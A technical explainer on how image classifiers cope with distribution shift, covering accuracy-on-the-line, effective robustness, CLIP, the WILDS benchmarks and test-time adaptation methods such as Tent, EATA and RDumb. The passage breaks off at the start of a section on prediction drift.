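The line is straightest when both accuracies are put on the probit scale. This scale replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard normal curve that has the share a of the curve's area below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the scale stretches out the crowded region near 100%. The relation is then

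Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

A line through only AlexNet and PNASNet in the first table has slope u = 0.941 and intercept v = −0.305. ResNet-152 has an old accuracy of 78.3%, or 0.782 on the probit scale. For this model, the line predicts 0.941 × 0.782 − 0.305 = 0.431, or an accuracy of 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, each network has a skill s, and the network is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy on the whole set is

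Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale this is a straight-line function of skill. Two test sets then give two straight-line functions of the same s, and eliminating s leaves a straight line between the two accuracies, with

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

A negative v means that the second set is harder on average. Recht and colleagues offer this account as an illustration and warn against treating it as the true explanation. It assumes that the same pictures are difficult for every network, which would fail if, for example, one network had been trained on a very different collection.

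Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models on several pairs of datasets. A straight line relating probit-scaled accuracy on ImageNet to that on ImageNetV2 explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. The equivalent line explained 98.4% for satellite photographs, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. On CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt test set, even old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer, or on more images of the same kind, moved a model along the line but not above it.

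When developers improve a classifier's accuracy on familiar images, its accuracy on new images also improves, but the gap between the two narrows slowly.

### Robustness measured from the line

Suppose a new training method raises accuracy on ImageNetV2. It may have made the network more robust, or it may simply have made a better network that moved along the line like any other. Taori and colleagues separate the two with effective robustness:

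ρ = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the old set)

Here β is the accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary network. For a model with 75% accuracy on the old test set, the line above predicts 62.9% on ImageNetV2. If the model scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6.1 points. This example is realistic, because OpenAI's CLIP models lost only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, roughly half the usual loss.

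High effective robustness doesn't necessarily make a model the best choice. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, so the second loses far more accuracy but is still more accurate after the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a method causes in a given network. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist deliberately constructed alterations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but in the ResNet-50 networks among them, this training lowered accuracy under shift by an average of 8.5 points.

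Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, many of them trained for robustness, under 213 conditions and found that resistance to synthetic corruptions like those in ImageNet-C mostly didn't carry over to natural shifts. Across the models outside the standard group, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. Several models resisted corruptions well but gained nothing on the new photographs.

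The one clear exception was a network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, which had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Training on distorted textures may help with paintings because their textures are also unusual, while ordinary photographs from Flickr leave little for it to correct.

Training on larger and more varied collections was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. One network trained on 300 million Google images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, less than the 8.6 predicted by the trend line. Another network trained on the same collection was slightly below the line.

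### Why CLIP models sit above the line

CLIP's gains were much larger, and researchers disagreed about what caused them. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the text prompts used to name the classes, and the training loss.

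Training on a random part of a collection only moves a model along the line, so the number of images could be ruled out. To test the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network on these photographs with the text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both were close to the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP.

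They then tried to get the same robustness with almost no language, using about 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce it. They pretrained a network on the photographs alone, then trained it to classify, using labels found by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Changing the prompts raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy. Other contrastive losses, which pull matching pairs together as CLIP's does, gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet.

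That left the training distribution. The experiments are well controlled, although their models were far less accurate than OpenAI's. They show that the choice of training images matters, but not which property of the images is responsible. Fang and colleagues credit diversity. A less flattering possibility, similar to one Li and colleagues raised about ImageNet-C, is that the web collection already contains pictures like those in the tests.

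In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found reasons to suspect that CLIP benefits from training images similar to the test images. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, had near duplicates in the web collection LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

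Sketches with many lookalikes might be easier to classify, so the researchers removed the lookalikes from the training data. For each test picture, they measured its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining pictures, none of which was closer to a test picture than ImageNet's closest match. The new model's accuracy on the corresponding tests fell only slightly, so close lookalikes explain little of CLIP's performance.

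Deleting the closest drawings leaves many others in the collection. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) goes further by training CLIP on LAION-Natural, about 57 million natural images with the renditions removed. At every scale tested, these models were significantly less accurate on renditions than CLIP models trained on equally large random samples of LAION, in which an estimated 8% to 14% of the images were renditions.

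The two results are compatible because CLIP can need drawings in its training data without needing near copies of the test drawings. This evidence suggests that diverse data helps largely because it is likely to include the kind of picture the model later has to classify. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), which compares CLIP models trained on separate data sources and on combinations of them, also supports this explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues summarise its finding as interpolation, meaning that the robustness of a model trained on two sources falls between that of models trained on each source alone.

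ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, so drawings can hardly explain CLIP's advantage on it. Part of that advantage may come from how effective robustness is defined. ImageNet-trained networks are favored on the old test set, where 2.67% of images have near duplicates in their training data, compared with 0.14% in LAION-400M. A model that isn't favored in this way scores lower on the old set, so its predicted score on the new set is also lower and easier to exceed. It is not known how much of the 6 points this explains.

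An operator who wants to use such a model needs to check whether the web is likely to contain many pictures like the ones the camera will take. The operator also needs to check the effect of fine-tuning, since Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness declined almost steadily during fine-tuning.

### Animals at new camera sites

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in real applications. It includes photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and microscope images of tissue. Both are probably scarcer on the web than drawings of dogs, especially the tissue images.

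Its wildlife dataset, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The task is to identify the animal, if any, from 182 classes. The test cameras are at sites not in the training set, so the background, lighting and angle are new. The mix of species also differs, so this is a label shift as well as a covariate shift.

The score is macro F1. For each species, precision is the share of photographs labeled as that species that actually show it, and recall is the share of photographs showing the species that the classifier labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a precision of 80% and a recall of 40% give 53%. Macro F1 averages F1 over all species, counting a rare cat as much as a common deer.

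A standard network scored 47.0 on new photographs from the training sites and 31.0 on photographs from new sites. Koh and colleagues tried CORAL, a training method that penalises differences between sites in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. It scored 32.8 at new sites, recovering about 11% of the loss. Two other methods designed for distribution shift scored 23.9 and 15.1, both worse than ordinary training.

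Miller and colleagues found that the linear relationship between accuracy at familiar and new camera sites in iWildCam was different for models pretrained on ImageNet and models trained only on the camera-trap photographs. A linear fit explained 88% of the variation in the pretrained group and 54% in the other, so accuracy at familiar sites predicts accuracy at new sites much less closely than accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2.

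### Tumour patches from a new hospital

The line does not hold at all on Camelyon17, the hospital dataset. The images are small patches from slides of lymph node tissue, and the classifier decides whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained on three, used the fourth to choose settings, and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its slides looked the most different. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

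Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth and 70.3% at the fifth. The first figure is probably inflated, because those patches come from the same slides as the training patches. CORAL reduced accuracy at the fifth hospital to 59.5%.

To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and earlier work that Koh and colleagues cite closed the gap on a related dataset by varying the stain colours during training. Knowing the cause made this specific remedy possible, whereas the general-purpose methods had failed.

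All these scores are early baselines for the benchmark, and newer models may do considerably better. The variation behind the averages is a more lasting finding than the scores themselves. Ten runs that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of 6.4 points in accuracy at the fifth hospital. Among the models Miller and colleagues tested, those with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between the two accuracies, and strong augmentation reduced the spread without removing it.

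The correlation can even turn negative, so that the model with the better test score does worse in use. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer, can be enough to cause this. Suppose some training patches have wrong labels. A flexible model can fit them by giving weight to irrelevant details, such as a faint tint. This barely lowers the test score as long as the tint hardly varies, but at a hospital with a much stronger tint, the same weight can overturn correct predictions. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error after a shift, which gives conditions under which noise and nuisance features make that error large.

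A hospital therefore can't rely on a model's score from other sites, and even testing the model at one outside site may not be enough. The Camelyon17 network scored about 85% at the fourth hospital but nearly 15 points lower at the fifth.

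## Adapting normalization layers: batch statistics and Tent on corrupted CIFAR-10

Without labels, images from a new hospital or a foggy road can't be used to check a classifier's answers, but they can be used to measure how far the values inside the network have moved since training. Batch-statistics adaptation uses these images only to recompute the averages stored in the network's batch normalization layers. Tent and EATA also adjust a few weights in those layers to minimize the entropy of the network's predictions. All three methods are commonly tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at five severities, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. These images are 32 pixels wide and fall into ten classes, such as ship, frog and truck.

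### What a normalization layer stores

Each layer of an image network produces many channels. A channel is a grid of values that measures one feature across the picture, for example vertical edges. Batch normalization rescales every channel in two steps:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ · x̂ + β

Here x is a value in the channel, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and the shift β are learned weights. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch, over all positions in all its images. Afterwards developers usually freeze them at averages over the training set, so that the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the other images in its batch.

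The frozen mean and standard deviation become wrong when a corruption changes the channel's values. In an invented example, a channel has one value for each of four pictures, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Fog halves every value and adds 11, so the mean becomes 16 and the standard deviation becomes 2.5.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
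| Clean value | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Clean, normalized | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Foggy value | 12.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| Foggy, normalized with training statistics | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Foggy, normalized with batch statistics | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Many networks set negative values to zero after this step. If γ is 1 and β is 0, the channel is active for two of the four clean pictures. When the layer uses its training statistics, the channel is active for all four foggy pictures, so later layers receive values unlike those they learned from. If the layer instead uses the mean and variance of the foggy batch, it produces exactly the same values as for the clean pictures.

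They come back because the invented fog changed every value by the same linear rule. If noise instead raised the first value from 3 to 13 and left the other three unchanged, picture 1 would move above pictures 2 and 3, and no choice of mean and variance could restore the order. Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (2021), in *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise explain that normalization can undo a shift or stretch of a whole distribution but not a change in its shape.

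### Statistics from the incoming images

AdaBN (2016) recomputed the batch-normalization statistics to move a classifier from one image collection to another. In 2020, two groups independently tried recomputing them for corrupted images: Schneider, Rusak and colleagues in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, and Nado, Padhy and colleagues in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also applied the method to corruptions.

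A handful of images gives a poor estimate of a mean, so Schneider and colleagues mix the new statistics with the old:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

μ_s is the training mean, μ_t is the mean of the n incoming images, and N sets how many images the training mean counts for. The variance follows the same rule. If eight foggy images have a mean of 16, the training mean is 10 and N is 16, the layer uses a mean of 12.

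They tested this on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, whose mean corruption error is 76.7 without adaptation. Using only the new statistics, the network needed about eight images to match that score, and its gains levelled off after 16 to 32. With N = 16, a single image lowered the error to 71.4. With all the images of a condition, the error fell to 62.2 and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network's accuracy on clean images is 76.1%, so the new statistics recovered 31% of the accuracy lost to corruption.

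Nado and colleagues stored the statistics of the first batch from each condition, reused them for all later batches, and lost only a little of the gain. An operator whose camera has a constant fault could therefore adapt once, and the prediction for each image would then no longer depend on the other images in its batch.

Models with more robust training gained less. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix rose from 58.1% to 64.5%, about half the gain of an ordinary ResNet-50. For a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the mean corruption error barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that performance dropped for a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suspect that its stored statistics already reflect many pictures that resemble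 the corrupted ones, which is close to Li and colleagues' argument about web-trained models and ImageNet-C.

Batch statistics also reduced accuracy on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set of ordinary photographs. Nado and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.3%, although its calibration error improved from 0.085 to 0.065. According to them, the training statistics still describe these photographs well. If so, recomputing the statistics only replaces a precise estimate with a noisy one. The method is better suited to a change of sensor or weather than to a change in the choice of scenes.

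### Tent: lowering entropy while the model runs

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjust γ and β. For each batch, their method does the following:

1. Compute the mean and variance of every channel from the batch, and use them instead of the training statistics.
2. Predict a class for each image and output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of each image's class probabilities, and average it over the batch.
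4. Calculate the gradient, which gives the change in average entropy for a small change in each γ and β, and move them all one small step in the direction that lowers the entropy.
5. Process the next batch with the new γ and β.

Tent's update from a batch does not benefit that batch's own predictions. The method changes only γ and β, which together make up less than 1% of the model's weights. Wang and colleagues restrict the update because the weights are the only remaining trace of the training data, and changing all of them could make the model drift away from what it learned.

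The case for minimizing entropy is that it correlates with error. On corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and stronger corruption raised entropy. But a model can trivially lower the entropy for a single image by giving all the probability to the class it already considers most likely. Tent makes this harder by sharing γ and β across the batch, so one adjustment has to lower the entropy for many different images at once.

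On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, a 26-layer ResNet misclassified 40.8% of the images. Batch statistics cut this to 17.3% and Tent to 14.3%, after a first pass through the images to adapt. But Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when Wang and colleagues applied a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

### The leading class gains, right or wrong

The effect of an entropy update on one image follows from a short calculation, which *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out in full. Raising the score z_k of class k raises that class's probability and lowers all the others:

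∂p_k/∂z_k = p_k(1 − p_k), and ∂p_j/∂z_k = −p_j p_k for every other class j

Since the derivative of −p log p is −(log p + 1), the entropy H changes with z_k by

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + 1) + p_k · Σ_j p_j(log p_j + 1)

The sum over all classes equals 1 − H, which leaves

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + H)

Suppose the classifier gives a picture the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The entropy H is 0.80, and its gradients with respect to the three class scores are about −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15. To lower the entropy, an update moves each score against its gradient, so cat goes up and the other two go down. A step of size one would change the probabilities to 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07. Tent pushes the scores in these directions indirectly, by updating γ and β.

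The formula does not use the correct label. A class gains whenever its probability exceeds e^(−H), which is 0.45 here. The leading class always exceeds this threshold unless all classes are tied.

Training with labels would use a different gradient, p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for each of the others. If the picture shows a dog, the gradient is 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so the update lowers the cat score and raises the dog score. Zhou and colleagues' condition for a useful update depends on the dot product h · g of the two gradients. Here it is about +0.14 if the animal is a cat, −0.33 if it is a dog and −0.32 if it is a fox. If such pictures show cats 70% of the time, dogs 20% and foxes 10%, matching the predicted probabilities, the gains and losses average to zero.

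In this simple analysis, sharpening the scores helps only when the top class is correct more often than its predicted probability implies. Tent can do better because it uses the same weights for every image. An update that makes the model more confident on clear pictures of cats may also correct its prediction for an unclear one. Shared weights can also spread a confident error to other images.

### EATA: choosing which images to learn from

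*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that adapting on the images with the highest entropy can make a model worse. Its method, EATA, keeps Tent's update but adds two filters and a penalty.

The first filter removes uncertain images. An image with entropy E gets the weight exp(E₀ − E) if E is below a threshold E₀, and zero otherwise. The threshold is 0.4 times the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.92 for ten classes. The cat image above, with entropy 0.80, would have a weight of 1.13, while an image with entropy 0.2 would have a weight of 2.06.

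EATA's second filter excludes redundant images from the update. It keeps a running average of the class probabilities of the images it has used, and skips a new image if its probabilities are too similar to that average. It measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two are identical.

The penalty is there to limit forgetting, meaning a loss of accuracy on unshifted images after the model has adapted to shifted ones. It adds to the entropy

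λ · Σ_i ω_i(θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

where θ_i runs over all the γ and β, and θ_i⁰ is the value after training. The importance ω_i is large if a small change in that weight would strongly affect the model's loss on familiar pictures. EATA estimates it from unlabelled, unshifted images, using the model's own predictions as labels. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 such images, although a few hundred were enough.

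The following shares of lost accuracy recovered are based on their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Clean accuracy is again 76.1%.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 18.0 | – |
| Batch statistics | 33.5 | 27% |
| Tent | 42.6 | 42% |
| EATA | 47.8 | 51% |

Most of EATA's advantage comes from the entropy filter. Under Gaussian noise, that filter alone cut Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%. The second filter lowered the error to 65.0%, but its main benefit was saving computation, because it cut the images used in updates from 26,694 to 19,121 out of 50,000. The penalty made little difference on corrupted images but kept clean accuracy near its original level, whereas Tent's fell. The filters and the penalty mattered more when Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions in one stream.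 Tent's accuracy dropped to 2.3%, below the source model's 18.0%, while EATA reached 26.6%.

### Seventy-five conditions, one by one

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared the three methods on each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Their source model was a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer ResNet with many more channels than usual, trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. Each combination had 10,000 images in batches of 200, so Tent made 50 updates on each. They restored the original model before every new combination.

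The model comes from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, which lists its clean accuracy as 94.78%. The shares in the table use that figure.

| Severity | Source (%) | Batch statistics (%) | Tent (%) | EATA (%) | Share recovered by batch statistics | Share recovered by Tent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 | 90.41 | 44% | 50% |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 | 88.39 | 52% | 58% |
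| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 | 86.55 | 58% | 64% |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 | 83.48 | 58% | 63% |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 | 79.69 | 60% | 65% |

Over all 75 conditions, batch statistics gained 12.17 points and EATA 12.25, each recovering 57% of the accuracy lost to corruption. Tent gained 13.29 points and recovered 62%. Tent's gain in points was six times as large at the highest severity as at the lowest, but the share of lost accuracy it recovered rose only from 50% to 65%. Even with Tent, accuracy at the highest severity remained 13 points below clean accuracy.

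Tent's small lead over batch statistics is probably real for this model, because Tent was ahead at every severity and in every family of corruptions. Guha Majumdar and Saha warn against ranking the three methods because the confidence intervals for their average gains overlap (10.28 to 16.29 points for Tent, 9.40 to 15.10 for batch statistics). But these intervals are wide mainly because the conditions differ so much, and both methods were tested under the same conditions.

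The figures also match older ones to the first decimal. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) reported errors at the highest severity of 43.5% for the source model, 20.4% with batch statistics and 18.6% with Tent. Such close agreement suggests that both teams used the same downloadable model, so it confirms the measurements but adds no evidence about other models.

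### An EATA that hardly adapted

In the 2026 study, EATA's accuracy differed from that of batch statistics by only 0.09 points on average, which seems surprising given its clear lead over Tent on ImageNet-C. Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that reliability filtering can prevent most of the adaptation.

Their settings offer a more specific explanation. They used a similarity threshold of 0.05 and a penalty weight of 2,000, the values Niu and colleagues used for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, Niu and colleagues used 0.4 and 1. This difference strongly affects the second filter. If the running average is spread evenly over C classes, no set of class probabilities can have a cosine similarity to it below 1/√C. This minimum is 0.03 for 1,000 classes, so confident images can pass a threshold of 0.05, but it is 0.32 for ten classes, so no image can. With ten classes, an image could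 pass only if the average were uneven and the image were assigned to a class nearly absent from it.

In Niu and colleagues' experiments, with the threshold at 0.4, about 8,150 of every 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images contributed to the updates. Averaged over all 75 conditions, EATA lowered a ResNet-26's error from 28.4% to 19.7%, slightly better than Tent's 20.2%. The near-zero effect in the 2026 study is therefore weak evidence against EATA, but it shows that a setting carried over from another dataset can easily disable a method without any visible failure.

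### Why re-normalizing gives most of the gain

In the 2026 study, batch statistics alone achieved 92% of Tent's average gain without using gradients or changing any learned weights. The gains were largest for noise and smallest for weather.

| Corruption family | Batch statistics (points) | Tent (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 25.94 | 27.95 |
| Blur | 14.40 | 15.42 |
| Digital (contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG) | 7.26 | 8.37 |
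| Weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) | 4.55 | 5.10 |

Re-normalizing helps most with noise, even though it cannot remove the noise. Noise adds variance to channels that respond to fine detail, and every later layer then works with values outside its usual range. Dividing by the new, larger standard deviation brings the values back into that range. Nado and colleagues found that the correction has to start in the early layers. When they used batch statistics only in the last normalization layer, the results were worse than with no adaptation. There is less accuracy to recover under the weather corruptions because this source model stays fairly accurate under them.

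Tent's updates can then add only limited further improvement. Changing γ and β scales and shifts whole channels, as re-normalizing has already done. The label-free gradient can strengthen or weaken channels, for instance by weakening one that carries mostly noise, but it cannot create a new feature. Later methods that allow larger changes did somewhat better. *ViDA* (2023) lists six such methods, including its own, with errors between 15.8% and 20.2% at the highest severity, compared with 20.4% for batch statistics. The best of them recovered about 72% of the lost accuracy, while batch statistics recovered 60%.

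Re-normalizing probably also helps Tent's entropy updates work. The hardest of the 75 conditions was impulse noise at the highest severity, where the source model classified only 27.08% of the images correctly. That is about as low as the digit classifier's accuracy on house numbers, which Tent reduced further. Here batch statistics raised accuracy to 63.73%, so most top predictions were already correct when the entropy updates began, and Tent reached 66.96%.

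The share of Tent's gain that comes from batch statistics varies, and in Niu and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C it is only 63% at the highest severity.

### Harm on mild corruptions

Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Batch statistics and EATA lowered it in the same 6 conditions and in fog at severity 2. The source model already classified at least 90% of these images correctly. Its training statistics fitted them well, and statistics estimated from 200 images were less precise.

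Adaptation reduced accuracy most on slightly brightened pictures, by 1.14 points with Tent, 0.89 with EATA and 0.79 with batch statistics. Tent's loss is small beside its 40-point gain under impulse noise. But if a camera produces slightly bright pictures 98% of the time and severe impulse noise 2% of the time, always running Tent would be worse than never adapting, because on average it would gain 0.80 points from the noise and lose 1.12 from the brightness.

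The conditions under which adaptation does harm also vary between models. Zhang and colleagues' model, tested on the same CIFAR-10-C benchmark, lost accuracy under JPEG compression as well. An operator can measure the risk by running the adapted model on labelled, unshifted images before turning adaptation on in deployment.

### The conditions of the test

Batch size had a modest effect. On six of the corruptions, at severities 3 and 5, batch statistics reached 82.27% accuracy with batches of 32 images and 83.62% with 512, compared with 68.51% for the source model. Tent peaked at 85.06% with batches of 128 and fell to 84.77% with 512. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates, about 20 for 10,000 images at a size of 512 and 79 at 128. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that this trade-off explains Tent's peak, but they did not test it separately.

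They also ran 256 batches through six corruptions without resetting the model, and saw no collapse. Tent can do worse with longer streams and smaller batches. *FoCTTA* (2025) reports an error of 46.5% for Tent on all 15 corruptions with batches of 32 and no resets, which is higher than the unadapted model's error.

The study tests one model on one dataset of very small images, and it only partially reimplements EATA. Its main test also favors adaptation. All 10,000 images in a condition have the same corruption at the same severity, the ten classes are equally common, and the model is reset whenever the corruption changes. A deployed camera provides no signal for when to reset the model.

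Better training prevents more of the accuracy loss than these methods recover. In RobustBench's ranking, a WideResNet-40-2 trained with AugMix averages 88.82% on CIFAR-10-C without adaptation, and the best entries reach 92.78%. Tent brought the study's ordinary model, which is five times as wide, to 86.75%. Part of AugMix's advantage may come from its training images resembling the test corruptions, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found on ImageNet-C. Tent and batch statistics remain useful to an operator who cannot retrain the model. A developer who can retrain may be able to combine better training with adaptation, since Schneider and colleagues' network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix still gained 6.4 points from new batch statistics.

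## Adapting for millions of images: the Continually Changing Corruptions test

Researchers usually test methods such as Tent and EATA on one corruption at a time and restore the source model before starting the next. A deployed camera may run for months without anyone restoring the model, so errors have much longer to build up. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to measure adaptation over long periods.

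### What restoring the model hides

Restoring the model between conditions prevents damage done under fog from carrying over into snow, but it also keeps every trial short. One ImageNet-C condition has 50,000 images, or about 780 updates with batches of 64, so a method that declines slowly may not run long enough for the decline to be visible.

Researchers had already joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at the highest severity, into one stream of 750,000 images. Tent's accuracy fell below the source model's on this stream, but Press and colleagues found it too short to reveal slower declines. The stream's difficulty also jumps from one corruption to the next, so accuracy can fall because the images got harder. All its changes are abrupt, whereas changes such as nightfall or dust collecting on a lens are gradual.

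### Two corruptions at a time

Press and colleagues generate a CCC run as follows:

1. Choose two ImageNet-C corruptions, such as motion blur and Gaussian noise, and divide the severity of each into steps of a quarter, from 0 to 5.
2. Apply every combination of severities to 5,000 photographs and measure the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50.
3. Find a path from the first corruption alone to the second alone. Each step weakens the first or strengthens the second by a quarter, and accuracy stays as close as possible to a target.
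4. At each step, draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, crop and flip them at random, and apply both corruptions.
5. Choose a third corruption and continue in the same way, up to 7.5 million images.

The target accuracy is 34% at the easy level, 17% at medium and 2% at hard. Each level has three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions, giving 27 runs in all. At the medium level, the transition from one corruption to another takes 34 steps on average. At the middle speed, that is 68,000 images, so a run contains about 110 transitions. A model that adapts on batches of 64 makes about 117,000 updates per run.

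The source model's accuracy stays nearly constant, so harder images cannot explain a drop in the adapted model's accuracy. CCC is still artificial because all its images come from the same 50,000 photographs and the classes arrive in random order.

### Most methods end up below the source model

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50. ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps the weights near their original values.

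| Method | 15 joined corruptions | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA and CoTTA look safe on the joined stream but collapse on CCC. CoTTA collapses even though Wang, Fink and colleagues designed it for changing conditions and gave it two safeguards. It keeps two copies of the model, a student that learns from the teacher's predictions and a teacher whose weights slowly follow the student's. It also resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values at every step. Batch statistics do better on CCC than Tent, CoTTA or ETA because they involve no learned updates, so errors can't accumulate.

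RDumb is ETA, except that it restores all the weights to their source values every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. Press and colleagues chose this interval using four corruptions that are not in the test. Accuracy on those was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000, so the exact interval matters little once it is long enough. Resetting every 1,000 updates does little harm because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 updates, then declines more slowly than it rose.

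Assuming a clean accuracy of 76.1%, RDumb recovered 37% of the lost accuracy at the medium level and 11% at the hard level, where it still misclassified nine images in ten.

EATA's penalty prevents collapse in the ResNet-50 but not in every network. With a vision transformer, EATA averaged 38.5% accuracy at the medium level, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted transformer and 50.2% for RDumb. EATA had appeared to work with the transformer on the joined stream, where it reached 44.4%, compared with 40.1% without adaptation. Doubling the penalty's weight cut accuracy on CCC to 16.5%.

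### How predictions drift towards a few classes

An entropy update makes each image's leading class more probable, whether or not that class is correct. Suppose noise leads a classifier to label too many pictures "dog". The update makes "dog" more probable for those pictures, and because all images share the adapted weights, the classifier also starts to label some ambiguous pictures of cats and foxes "dog". The next update then reinforces even more wrong labels.

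Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analyse this loop in a classifier that sorts numbers into two classes. It stores an average for each class and updates it with the numbers it assigns to that class:

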